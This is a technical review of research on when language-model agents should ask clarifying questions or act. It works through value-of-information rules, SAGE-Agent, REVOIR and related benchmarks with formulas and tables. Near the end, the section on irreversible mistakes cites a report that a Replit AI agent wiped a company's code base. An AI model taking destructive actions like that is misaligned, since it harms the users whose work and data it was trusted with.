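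The animal game suggests that the agent overestimated the value of questions. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess without questions is right 1% of the time, which matches both models' accuracy. After a yes-no question, the agent can guess one animal if the answer is "yes" and another if it is "no", which raises its chance of being right to at most 2%. With a reward of 1, the question's VoI is therefore at most 0.01, or 0.02 if "maybe" is a third possible answer. An agent with accurate beliefs and one-step lookahead would never ask about animals at a cost of 0.05. Yet at that cost GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per game and Gemini asked 4.2, so their calculated values must have been several times too high.

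The error can be large. In the published animal game, once the agent knew the animal was a mammal, it reported 5% confidence in its best guess but calculated a VoI of 0.26 for another question. If no animal had a probability above 5%, the true VoI could not exceed 0.10, even with three possible answers.

This error helped GPT-4.1 because its inflated estimates made up for its short planning horizon. Seven perfectly chosen yes-no questions can tell 100 animals apart, and at 0.05 each they deduct 0.35 from a reward of 1, so asking is the right policy even though one-step lookahead misses it. GPT-4.1 identified 74% of the animals and lost 0.57 per game to questions, for a net gain of 0.17. Gemini identified only 15% and lost 0.21 to questions, for a net loss of 0.06. Its overall gain at 0.05 per question came entirely from the diagnoses.

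At 0.20 per question, even seven perfect questions would cost 1.40, more than a correct animal answer earns. Diagnoses are still worth asking about, because in the detailed results Gemini got half of them right after seven questions, which would earn 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 at this cost. An agent that asked only about diagnoses and guessed the animals without asking would have scored about 3.7, far more than 0 or −0.96. This estimate is rough because the detailed results and the cost table disagree. The VoI agent probably scored so badly because it kept asking about animals, a mistake that a rule based on stakes should prevent.

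### How accurate were the beliefs?

Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the probability a model gave its top guess with how often that guess was right. Both models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses, perhaps because symptoms are noisy and overlap. VoI still did well on diagnoses, so the method can work even when the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate.

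This check covers only part of what the calculation uses. VoI also depends on how far the model's beliefs would move after each imagined answer, and a model can be well calibrated on its current top guess while overestimating how much it will learn from the next answer. That would explain how a model with reasonable calibration on animals could value questions so badly.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors when models re-estimated their beliefs during 20 Questions. Even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too soon, and both problems got worse as the conversation grew. The paper's method has the model check each candidate against every earlier answer, discards those that don't fit, and gives the rest equal probability instead of using the model's own probabilities.

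Stated confidence can be even less reliable. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues, some of whom are also Dong's co-authors, tested four open models on fixed 20 Questions conversations. When Llama 3.1 70B was asked to state its confidence, the figure was off by an average of about 60 percentage points. This error most directly affects the confidence-cutoff agent, which acts on the stated figure alone.

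Some of these errors can be corrected. Ding and colleagues used examples with known answers to fit a correction to a model's stated confidence on factual questions, and the average calibration error fell from 0.618 to 0.029. But a new task needs its own examples with known answers, and the method corrects only the model's current belief, not how that belief changes with new information.

Newer models may need less help. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian updates in 20 Questions and in an invented protein-classification task. Without reasoning, all five models soon drifted from Bayes' rule, and the probability they assigned to the right answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. Three of the models could also reason before answering, which greatly reduced their errors. The best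 of these, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in 20 Questions and matched the ideal agent on the simpler version of the protein task.

The same study suggests a problem with asking for each belief separately. When models gave related probabilities in separate conversations, they broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them in one conversation, it broke the rules in only 10% of scenarios. A VoI calculation compares the current belief with the beliefs after several imagined answers. If each belief comes from a separate prompt, some of the difference between them may be inconsistency that the calculation counts as information. Having a reasoning model state all the beliefs together might help, but Filbry and colleagues didn't test a VoI rule.

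### What the designers still decide

Dong and colleagues say their experiments used predefined actions and clarifying questions so that they could study when to ask separately from how to write a good question. In 20 Questions, however, the model wrote its own candidate questions. The agent also knew all 100 animals and all 15 diseases in advance, whereas a user who says "clean up this folder" doesn't supply a list of possibilities.

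Each question adds the same cost, c, to the total. A real user may mind the tenth question more than the first, or find one long question harder to answer than three short ones. The rule would work with a more realistic cost, and Dong and colleagues propose studying users to find one. They also warn that a question can be useful to the agent but too personal for the user, who should be free to decline it.

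The researchers also chose the rewards. In these experiments, a correct diagnosis earns 10, ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. Every wrong diagnosis earns zero, whether the agent mistakes constipation for irritable bowel syndrome or misses appendicitis. If missing appendicitis carried a larger penalty, the fever question would have a different VoI even with the same beliefs.

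## Pricing questions about missing tool arguments in SAGE-Agent

Dong and colleagues gave their agent a list of possible intents in advance. When an agent works through software tools, the tools' definitions can supply much of such a list. A *tool call* is a command with a name and some arguments. To book a flight, for example, an agent might call a booking tool with a payment card, a date, two airports, a seat class and a price. The tool's definition gives the values an argument can take, such as economy, business or first for the seat class. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) present SAGE-Agent, which uses these definitions to give each possible call a probability and work out which argument is worth asking about.

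### What the user wants and what the model knows

An agent can be unsure about a booking because the user hasn't said which seat class they want, or because the language model lacks a fact, such as the fare. Suri and colleagues call the first *specification uncertainty* and the second *model uncertainty*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the two call for different actions. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or hand the task over. Only the user knows which seat class they want, but they probably don't know the fare, which the agent can get from another tool.

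A single confidence figure combines an agent's uncertainty about the request with its uncertainty about what to do next. A shopping agent told to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because the user gave no size, or because the shop has forty similar shirts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the model rate its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and only uncertainty about the request can trigger a question. The method was tested on simulated household tasks, half of them with details removed. On average across five models, it scored 73% higher than a single confidence figure on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions.

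Statisticians usually divide uncertainty differently, into the part that more knowledge would remove and the part that is random. That division doesn't fit an ambiguous request well, because the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking but not by thinking harder. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes specification uncertainty a separate term, defined as the expected fall in loss from revealing the user's intent, which is the same quantity as the EVPI.

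SAGE-Agent calculates specification uncertainty from the tool's definition instead of asking the model to rate its confidence. An argument has a certainty of 1 if the request determines its value, 1/k if it is missing and has k possible values, and 0.0001 if it is missing and open-ended, such as free text. Multiplying these figures gives the certainty of the whole call. The model still decides which arguments the request determines. If it fills in "economy" for someone who never mentioned a travel class, SAGE-Agent treats the class as certain and doesn't ask about it.

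### The value and cost of a question

Let π(c) be the probability that call c is the one the user wants. A question q about an argument sorts the possible calls into groups C₁, C₂ and so on, one for each answer. Its value is

EVPI(q) = Σ [max π(c) over the calls in Cₘ] − max π(c) over all calls, summing over the groups m.

The first term is the agent's chance of making the right call after the user answers, and the second is its chance before asking. Their difference is the question's VoI when the right call is worth 1, every other call is worth 0, and the user always answers correctly.

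The cost of a question depends on how often the agent has already asked about the same arguments:

Cost(q) = λ Σ nₐ, summing over the arguments a in the question,

where nₐ is the number of earlier questions about argument a. The first question about any argument is therefore free. SAGE-Agent picks the question with the highest EVPI minus cost, and stops asking when that score is below α times the probability of its best call. It also stops if that probability passes a fixed level or it reaches a maximum number of questions. In the experiments, λ was 0.5 and α was 0.1. (The paper says that a larger α leads to more questions, but under this rule it leads to fewer.)

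Suppose someone asks for a flight between two named airports on a given date but doesn't specify a seat class or payment card. They have one card on file, so three calls fit the request, one for each class, and each has a probability of 1/3. Asking about the card wouldn't distinguish between the calls, so its EVPI is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Asking about the class would identify the right call, so its EVPI is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. SAGE-Agent asks about the class, then books. An agent that considered only the wording of the request would find two missing details and might ask about both.

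If the user has two cards, there are six possible calls with a probability of 1/6 each. The question about the class now has an EVPI of 3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3, and the question about the card has 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. SAGE-Agent would ask about the class first simply because it has more possible values. (A single question covering both would score 5/6 and still be free, since the cost ignores how much work a question is to answer.)

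But suppose the user can correct a wrong class in half a minute, while a charge to the wrong card takes an hour to sort out. The expected loss from not knowing the class is then 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33 minutes, and the expected loss from not knowing the card is 1/2 × 60 = 30 minutes. If each question takes the user half a minute, an agent using VoI should ask only about the card. SAGE-Agent would ask about both, because its formula leaves out the stakes. The formula also treats the three classes as equally likely, although most people fly economy.

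The penalty for repeated questions can make the agent stop too early. In the case with one card, if the user replies "not first class", two calls remain, each with probability 1/2. A second question about the class has an EVPI of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, so its score is zero, below the stopping level of 0.05. The agent then books one of the two at random, however expensive a mistake would be.

### How well SAGE-Agent did

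Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a benchmark with 92 tools for documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files. It has 213 ambiguous requests, 241 complete ones and 198 that can't succeed as worded. To create ambiguous requests for the document tasks, the researchers hid up to three arguments of a successful call and had GPT-4o write requests that left them out. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

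SAGE-Agent was compared with four other methods. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and in this comparison it could also ask questions. ProCoT prompts the model to look for ambiguities first, and Active Task Disambiguation chooses questions by entropy. Domain-aware ReAct has the tool definitions in its prompt but doesn't calculate the value of a question. The table shows the share of tool calls on ambiguous requests that were exactly right, and the average number of questions per task.

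| Method | Right calls, GPT-4o | Questions, GPT-4o | Right calls, Qwen2.5 14B | Questions, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 54.6% | 1.41 |
| Domain-aware ReAct | 55.7% | 2.56 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
| ProCoT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 52.5% | 1.89 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.68 | 40.3% | 1.78 |

The paper's headline gain of 7–39% is relative and applies to GPT-4o. That is a lead of 4 to 17 percentage points, and with Qwen2.5, SAGE-Agent leads the best rival by only 2 points. The paper also reports that SAGE-Agent asks 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions, but the 2.7 figure comes from complete requests. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, the range is 1.5 to 2.5.

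Domain-aware ReAct is the fairest comparison for testing the calculation because it has the same tool definitions. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 4 percentage points more of the calls right than domain-aware ReAct and asked just over half as many questions, so the calculation reduced questions more than mistakes. The penalty for repeated questions probably explains only part of that reduction. In a smaller test, raising the penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 0.5 reduced questions on ambiguous requests by 18% and barely changed accuracy.

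SAGE-Agent was less good at telling which requests needed a question. With GPT-4o, it asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was complete, not far below the 1.39 it asked when something was missing. The other agents asked more than SAGE-Agent in both cases, with at least 2.1 questions per task on complete requests.

Both models in these tests are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital ownership tokens, ten of 15 models solved at most three of the ten synthetic tasks that required clarification. The two models with the best overall scores, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, each solved eight.

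### Turning the value of a question into a reward

SAGE-Agent repeats its calculation for every request. Researchers can instead train a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suri and colleagues did this with When2Call, a set of requests where the right response may be to ask, call a tool, decline or answer directly. A response of the right type earned up to 2 points. They multiplied this score by the certainty of the call if the model made one, and by one minus the certainty if it asked. When only the seat class is missing, the certainty is 1/3, so correctly asking earns up to 1.33 points. The maximum rises to almost 2 when an open-ended argument is missing, because the certainty is close to 0.

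Training with certainty weights raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 36.7% to 62.9%. Training without the weights reached 55.0% and 45.1%, so the weights added about 10 and 18 points. These figures come from the best of three runs, in which the models wrote their own responses. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to a set of ready-made responses, the weights slightly lowered accuracy.

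This reward reflects how much of the call is missing, so it roughly indicates whether asking a question would be valuable, but it doesn't measure the value of the particular question. A model that rightly asks about the seat class gets the same reward whether its question is clear or confusing.

### Rewarding information about the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score the question itself. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch another agent handle customer-service tasks and put questions to the customer when needed. During training, the researchers have the customer's true goal G in writing. The reward for a question Q with answer A is

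R = (1/L) [log P(G∣x, Q, A) − log P(G∣x)],

where x is the conversation so far and L is the length of G. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier for the model to predict, and it is zero if the clarifier doesn't ask.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange shoes and pay with a gift card. Asking how they want to pay scored 0.65, because the answer revealed the card's number, while asking them to confirm the shoes they had already chosen scored −0.05.

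Averaged over possible goals and answers, this kind of reward equals information gain, so it doesn't measure how much an answer matters to the user. In the booking with two cards, the class question removes 1.58 bits of uncertainty and the card question removes 1 bit, although the card matters far more to the user. The written goal determines what counts as relevant. Deng and colleagues had a language model remove personality descriptions such as "shy" from the goals, so the clarifier would get little reward for finding out that a customer was shy.

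The reward also depends on how the simulated customer behaves. When the customer was cooperative, the clarifier learnt to keep asking whether there was anything else, because the customer would then reveal the next part of the goal. The researchers therefore trained it with a stricter customer, who answered such questions with "No, that's all."

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate by 3.7 points, from 23.6% to 27.3%, and added 0.3 steps per task. Most of the gain came from 50 airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks. Missing information caused few of the failures, at least for the weaker agents. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without the clarifier, 17.8% with it, and only 18% when the customer explained everything at the start.

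The clarifier can also ask too late, because it steps in only after a tool call. In one case, a passenger wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it wasn't clear whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade.

### Measuring what the agent does with the answer

A question can be informative and relevant and still not help an agent that handles the answer badly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore measure the effect of asking on the agent's results. They take one point in a conversation and one hidden goal, and let the agent finish the task several times after asking a chosen question and several times by simply carrying on. The value of the question is the difference in average score:

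g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h).

Here h is the conversation so far, z is the information requested, Q is the expected score after asking for it, and V is the expected score from carrying on. The agent can still ask its own questions when it carries on, so a question it would have asked anyway adds little.

This reward comes closer to VoI than the others because it is in units of task success. It can reflect the stakes if the task's scoring does, and it subtracts a penalty for asking if the benchmark sets one. The main difference is that VoI is defined for an agent that makes the best use of the answer. In an example from the paper, an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting a coin toss. Learning the result is worth 0.5 to an agent that uses it and nothing to one that ignores it. Even with no penalty for asking, a question can have negative value if the agent misuses the answer. Good's theorem rules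 this out only for an ideal agent.

The value of a question also changes as the agent learns, so Huang and colleagues train the agent alongside a second model, the controller, which predicts the value of each possible question. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

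With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 43.8% for training with Deng and colleagues' reward and 49.2% for a VoI threshold adapted from Dong and colleagues. Its lead was much smaller elsewhere. On telecom customer service it beat the next best method by 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

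The tests used only simulated users. Training would be difficult without them, because each comparison requires replaying the same conversation with and without the question, keeping the user and goal the same.

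## Asking first or being corrected afterwards in REVOIR

Most of the methods described so far assume that a task ends when the agent acts, so the agent has to learn what the user wants before then. In a conversation, though, the user can often say "no, I meant the other one", and the agent can try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that acting then yields information too. The agent should therefore compare asking with an attempt that the user may correct, rather than with a single attempt. Their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), estimates the value of each option by prompting a language model and needs no training.

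### When a correction is better than a question

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives "Who was the king of England in 1688?" as an example of an ambiguous question. James II was king until December, when William III replaced him. Suppose an assistant thinks it 60% likely that the user means James. The right answer is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Having to answer a question first subtracts 0.2, and having to correct the assistant afterwards subtracts 0.3, because the user first has to read a wrong answer.

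If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, answering at once is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering at once is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.88,

and the assistant should answer. This is so even though a correction costs more than a question, because the user pays for a question every time but pays for a correction only when the guess is wrong.

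More generally, let c be the cost of asking, k the cost of a correction and p the probability that the first guess is right. If a reply and a correction both reveal the intent, asking loses c and acting first loses (1 − p)k on average. The assistant should ask when

(1 − p)k > c, or p < 1 − c/k.

This is the threshold from the file example with k in place of the stakes L, because when the user can fully correct a mistake, the stakes are only the burden of correcting it. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.33. With five equally likely readings, the assistant should still ask, because acting first would lose 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If a correction is no more of a burden than a question, asking first is never better.

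All this assumes that the user notices the mistake. Someone who doesn't know that England had two kings in 1688 may accept "James II" when they needed the king at the end of the year. If users notice a share d of wrong answers, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.28d. This is more than 0.8 only if they notice more than about 71% of wrong answers.

### How REVOIR compares the two

REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. In the question-answering tests, each turn goes as follows.

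1. The model writes five possible intents in plain language and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far. The program rescales the ratings to add up to 1, and these weights are the agent's belief, b.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each intent. The weighted average of these ratings, minus any cost of reading the answer, is R(b), the net reward of a single attempt.
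3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes that user's reply. The program then works out the new belief, b′, and what acting would be worth.
4. If the user can respond to the answer, the model also writes the correction that a user with each intent might give, and the program values a second attempt.

The two values are

V(act) = R(b) + E[R(b′) − C(correction)]

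V(ask) = E[V(act) at b′ − C(question) − C(reply)],

where C is the cost of a message and E averages over the intents and the simulated user's messages. The second term of V(act) is zero whenever the user accepts the answer, and it disappears if the conversation ends with the agent's answer. REVOIR asks its best question if V(ask) is greater than V(act), and otherwise acts. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole average value after a reply, without subtracting the value of acting now. The decision is the same either way.)

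To save computation, REVOIR assumes that the chance of a correction is 1 minus the largest weight in the belief, instead of simulating whether each user would accept the answer. In the 1688 example, that chance is 0.4, so V(act) is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, as before.

The shortcut can overestimate the value of acting, however, because it counts partial credit twice. Suppose a user who meant William would still give "James II" half marks before correcting it. R(b) then rises to 0.8 and V(act) to 1.08, which is more than a perfect answer is worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that an answer that prompts a correction would score about zero. That is reasonable for a question about which king someone means, but less so for a long answer that is partly useful.

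A reply also has to lead to a better answer. Good's theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best action, but a language model only samples an answer and may sample a bad one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version for this case. If each sampled answer has a probability of at least 1 − δ of scoring within ε of the best possible one, and scores run from 0 to 1, the best of K answers falls short of the optimum by at most

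ε + (1 − ε)δᴷ

on average. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.145 for one answer and about 0.06 for the better of two. REVOIR writes only one answer in these tests, so a question that would add 0.1 for an ideal agent has no guarantee of helping.

### Value against information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a version of CondAmbigQA with 2,000 ambiguous questions, keeping 200 of them for the final test. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had one reading of the question in mind, and a second copy of the model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In half the tests, the conversation ended when the agent answered. In the other half, the user could correct up to five wrong answers, and the conversation ended when the user accepted one.

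A message carried no penalty up to a word limit, beyond which the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. The limits ranged from 100 to 400 words for the agent and from 50 to 200 for the user. A short question with a short reply therefore carried no penalty, however many had come before, which favors agents that ask a lot.

REIGN, one of the rival methods, is the same program as REVOIR but uses information gain in place of task reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true intent, the expected reward of acting is −H(b), where H is entropy. With no costs or corrections, V(ask) − V(act) is then H(b) − E[H(b′)], which is the information gain. Comparing REVOIR with REIGN therefore tests whether it helps to value an answer by its effect on the task instead of by how much it reduces uncertainty. Another rival used the same belief but kept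 asking until the belief's entropy fell below a cutoff.

With GPT-5.4-mini, these two methods were about as correct as REVOIR when the agent's answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The next table gives figures for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and includes ReAct, the standard agent from the SAGE-Agent tests.

| Method | Questions, agent ends | Score | Questions, user ends | Corrections | Score |
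|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, lowest limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, highest limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy cutoff | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – | – |

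When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. Its total of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven word limits but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 at the lowest. The total rose for every other method. REIGN asked slightly fewer questions at the four highest limits, but the added corrections outnumbered the questions saved. REIGN treats certainty as valuable in itself, so it has no reason to leave a doubt for the user to settle later.

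REVOIR's main advantage in these figures is that it bothers the user less. The differences in score are small. When the user ended the conversation, ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR at most of the limits, but it needed five questions and corrections, compared with two to four for REVOIR. When the answer was final, a version of ReAct that sampled 20 responses at each turn and chose the best had the highest score, 0.564. It used about 74,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per conversation, compared with at most 21,500 for REVOIR.

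Whether REVOIR is the best choice also depends on how much the user minds being asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deducted a fixed amount from the score for each question or correction, and found that REVOIR came out ahead once the deduction exceeded 0.008 with final answers, or 0.002 with corrections. Their figures also imply an upper limit of about 0.022 per question at the lowest word limits, where 1.94 questions raised the score by 0.042 over answering at once. A user who minds a question more than that would be better off with an agent that never asks.

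A third option is to answer every interpretation of an ambiguous question at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions. When the model used some reasoning, direct answers like this scored higher than any of the interactive methods tested with it, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. This can be a good way to avoid both asking and being corrected when the question is factual, but it isn't possible when an agent has to delete one of two files.

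### How realistic were the corrections?

Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might send fewer corrections than the simulated user did, which would make acting first look even better. But they also rejected 7 of the 71 answers that the simulated user accepted. All nine had been told exactly which reading to look for, so the study doesn't measure how often users overlook a mistake in ordinary use.

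The automatic scores are also rough. When people preferred one of two answers, the score matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases, so a difference of 0.01 between methods means little.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user, who one time in five gave a reply such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's model of the user did not include such replies. With both Llama models, REVOIR still had the highest score when its answer was final. When corrections were allowed, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of REIGN and asked roughly half as many questions.

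### Making breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

The second test used the benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). A household agent in a text-based simulation has to prepare breakfast for one of 16 invented people, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. About five or six of these preferences apply to each task. The agent can look for objects, move them, cook and ask open questions. Its score is the share of relevant preferences it satisfies.

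Patel and colleagues had fine-tuned a model for this with a method called Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model that could see the preferences chose the right action at each step. The model in training then suggested a question that might have led it to the same action. Questions that made that action sufficiently more likely became training examples.

REVOIR used the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, without further training. Its best version listed 16 possible preferences and gave each its own probability. To estimate a question's value, it simulated a reply, wrote a plan for the meal, predicted the final state of the kitchen and checked which preferences the plan would meet. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005. The table shows results for people whose preferences were not in the training data or examples.

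| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For familiar people, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and Reflection-DPO 44.1%. Across new and familiar people, REVOIR therefore leads by 13 to 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The result for new people is more informative, because for familiar people REVOIR's examples included the full preferences of the person it was serving.

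It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from the VoI rule. When REVOIR tracked six complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. Without examples, most of the improvement therefore comes from giving each preference its own probability. The test didn't include an information-gain version, which would have helped separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the belief.

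REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because its calculation can't yet handle questions mixed with physical actions. It couldn't look in the fridge, find three kinds of milk and then ask which one to use. The other agents could, which put REVOIR at a disadvantage. The user couldn't correct the meal afterwards, so the household test provides no evidence about REVOIR's central idea.

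REVOIR is also limited by its one-step lookahead, which may be why it stopped after about two questions, even though each question carried almost no penalty and it still missed over 40% of the preferences. More questions might not have helped much, since the agent that always asked did no better with 22. An agent also has to remember and follow what the user tells it.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

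REVOIR uses its extra computation to simulate users. A simpler approach is to let an ordinary agent think longer and decide for itself whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this with ReAct and GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently.

Asking less makes sense when the user can correct the answer, and the prompt for those tests told the model about this option. But the agent also asked little when its first answer was final, and there it scored below REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used its extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether it had understood the question. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. (Haiku rarely asked under any method, and almost stopped asking when the user could correct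 it, except under REIGN.)

Other tests give mixed results. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) removed necessary details from programming problems, so that a model needed to ask an average of about 1.65 questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous factual questions, some from CondAmbigQA. Each paper tested at least one model with reasoning off and on.

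| Model | Test | Questions, reasoning off | Questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ClarifyCodeBench | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Ta and colleagues | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ta and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Ta and colleagues | 0.96 | 1.07 |

With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the complete programming problems (50.0%, up from 48.8%) but fewer of the ambiguous ones (34.3%, down from 38.2%). In the tests by Ta and colleagues, Qwen asked more and identified the intended reading 71% of the time, up from 64%. DeepSeek asked less and fell from 75% to 73%. Grok also asked less but stayed at 80%, so some of the questions it no longer asked were probably unnecessary.

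*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at withholding an answer when a question was unanswerable or lacked necessary information. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, however, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found that an older model asked more questions when prompted to reason. They gave models dialogues in which one person tells another what to build in Minecraft. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions when it replied directly, and 303 or 327 when prompted to reason first. Reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce the number of questions, but these results give little reason to expect that longer reasoning will make a model better at deciding when to ask.

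### When a mistake can't be undone

The case for acting first assumes that a second attempt can still earn nearly the full reward. This holds for a question about a king, where a wrong answer only wastes the user's time. Now let D be the damage that remains after the correction. Acting first loses (1 − p)(k + D) on average, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c/(k + D).

With the earlier penalties of 0.2 for a question and 0.3 for a correction, and no lasting damage, the agent should act if it is more than 33% sure. If a mistake leaves damage of 5, it needs to be more than 96% sure. The agent learns just as much from the correction as before, but the correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

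REVOIR's definitions allow for this, because the value of a second attempt depends on the state of the world after the first, but the tests never make use of it. In the question-answering test, a new answer replaced the old one, and only long messages were penalised. In the household test, the simulated user is instructed to correct the robot even after an irreversible error, so that it won't repeat the mistake. Such a correction helps with later breakfasts but not with the one already spoilt.

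Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a news report that an AI agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base. An agent with access to files, payments or email can do similar harm in a single step, and telling it afterwards what the user wanted doesn't undo the damage.

Even a reversible mistake can take a lot of work to fix if the agent builds on it. In the Minecraft dialogues, people mostly acted on ambiguous wording and then invited correction with questions like "like that?". This usually worked well, but one builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", misread the instruction and had to rebuild a lot. Given the same dialogue, a language model first asked whether to mirror the blocks. The cost of a correction, k, therefore depends on when the user sees the work. An agent that shows its first step can keep k small, while one that works alone overnight may have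 hours of work to redo.

An agent can sometimes make its first step reversible, for example by drafting an email instead of sending it. The user can then correct the draft as easily as a wrong answer, and the agent needs to ask only before sending it.

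## How people choose between acting and asking

The models so far describe how an agent should choose between acting and asking. People face the same choice when they get an unclear request. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people ask more often when their best available action has a higher expected regret, which equals the EVPI. If they do, uncertainty should affect their choice most when acting without an answer could have serious consequences.

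### A bartender with a long or short menu

In the first experiment, 125 people imagined scenes such as a customer walking into a bar that serves cocktails and soft drinks and asking, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks, or they could ask what the customer wanted. They read either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that customers almost certainly wanted one particular kind. The menu had two or four drinks of each kind, so a full answer meant listing four or eight drinks.

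With the long menu, uncertainty about the customer made the odds of asking about five times as high (plausible range two to twelve). With the short menu, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, but it made the odds of listing all four drinks about seven times as high. A full list serves every customer and takes little effort when it is short. Like using the holding folder in the file example, listing everything is a safe action that limits how much a question can be worth.

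### From regret to a chance of asking

In the model, a short list of the right kind of drink is worth 1 and a list of the wrong kind is worth 0. The full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the burden of the longer answer. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind. Giving the likelier short list then has an expected regret of ε, and giving the full list has a regret of δ, so the best answer has an expected regret of min(ε, δ). A logistic function turns this into a probability of asking:

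P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ [min(ε, δ) − c])).

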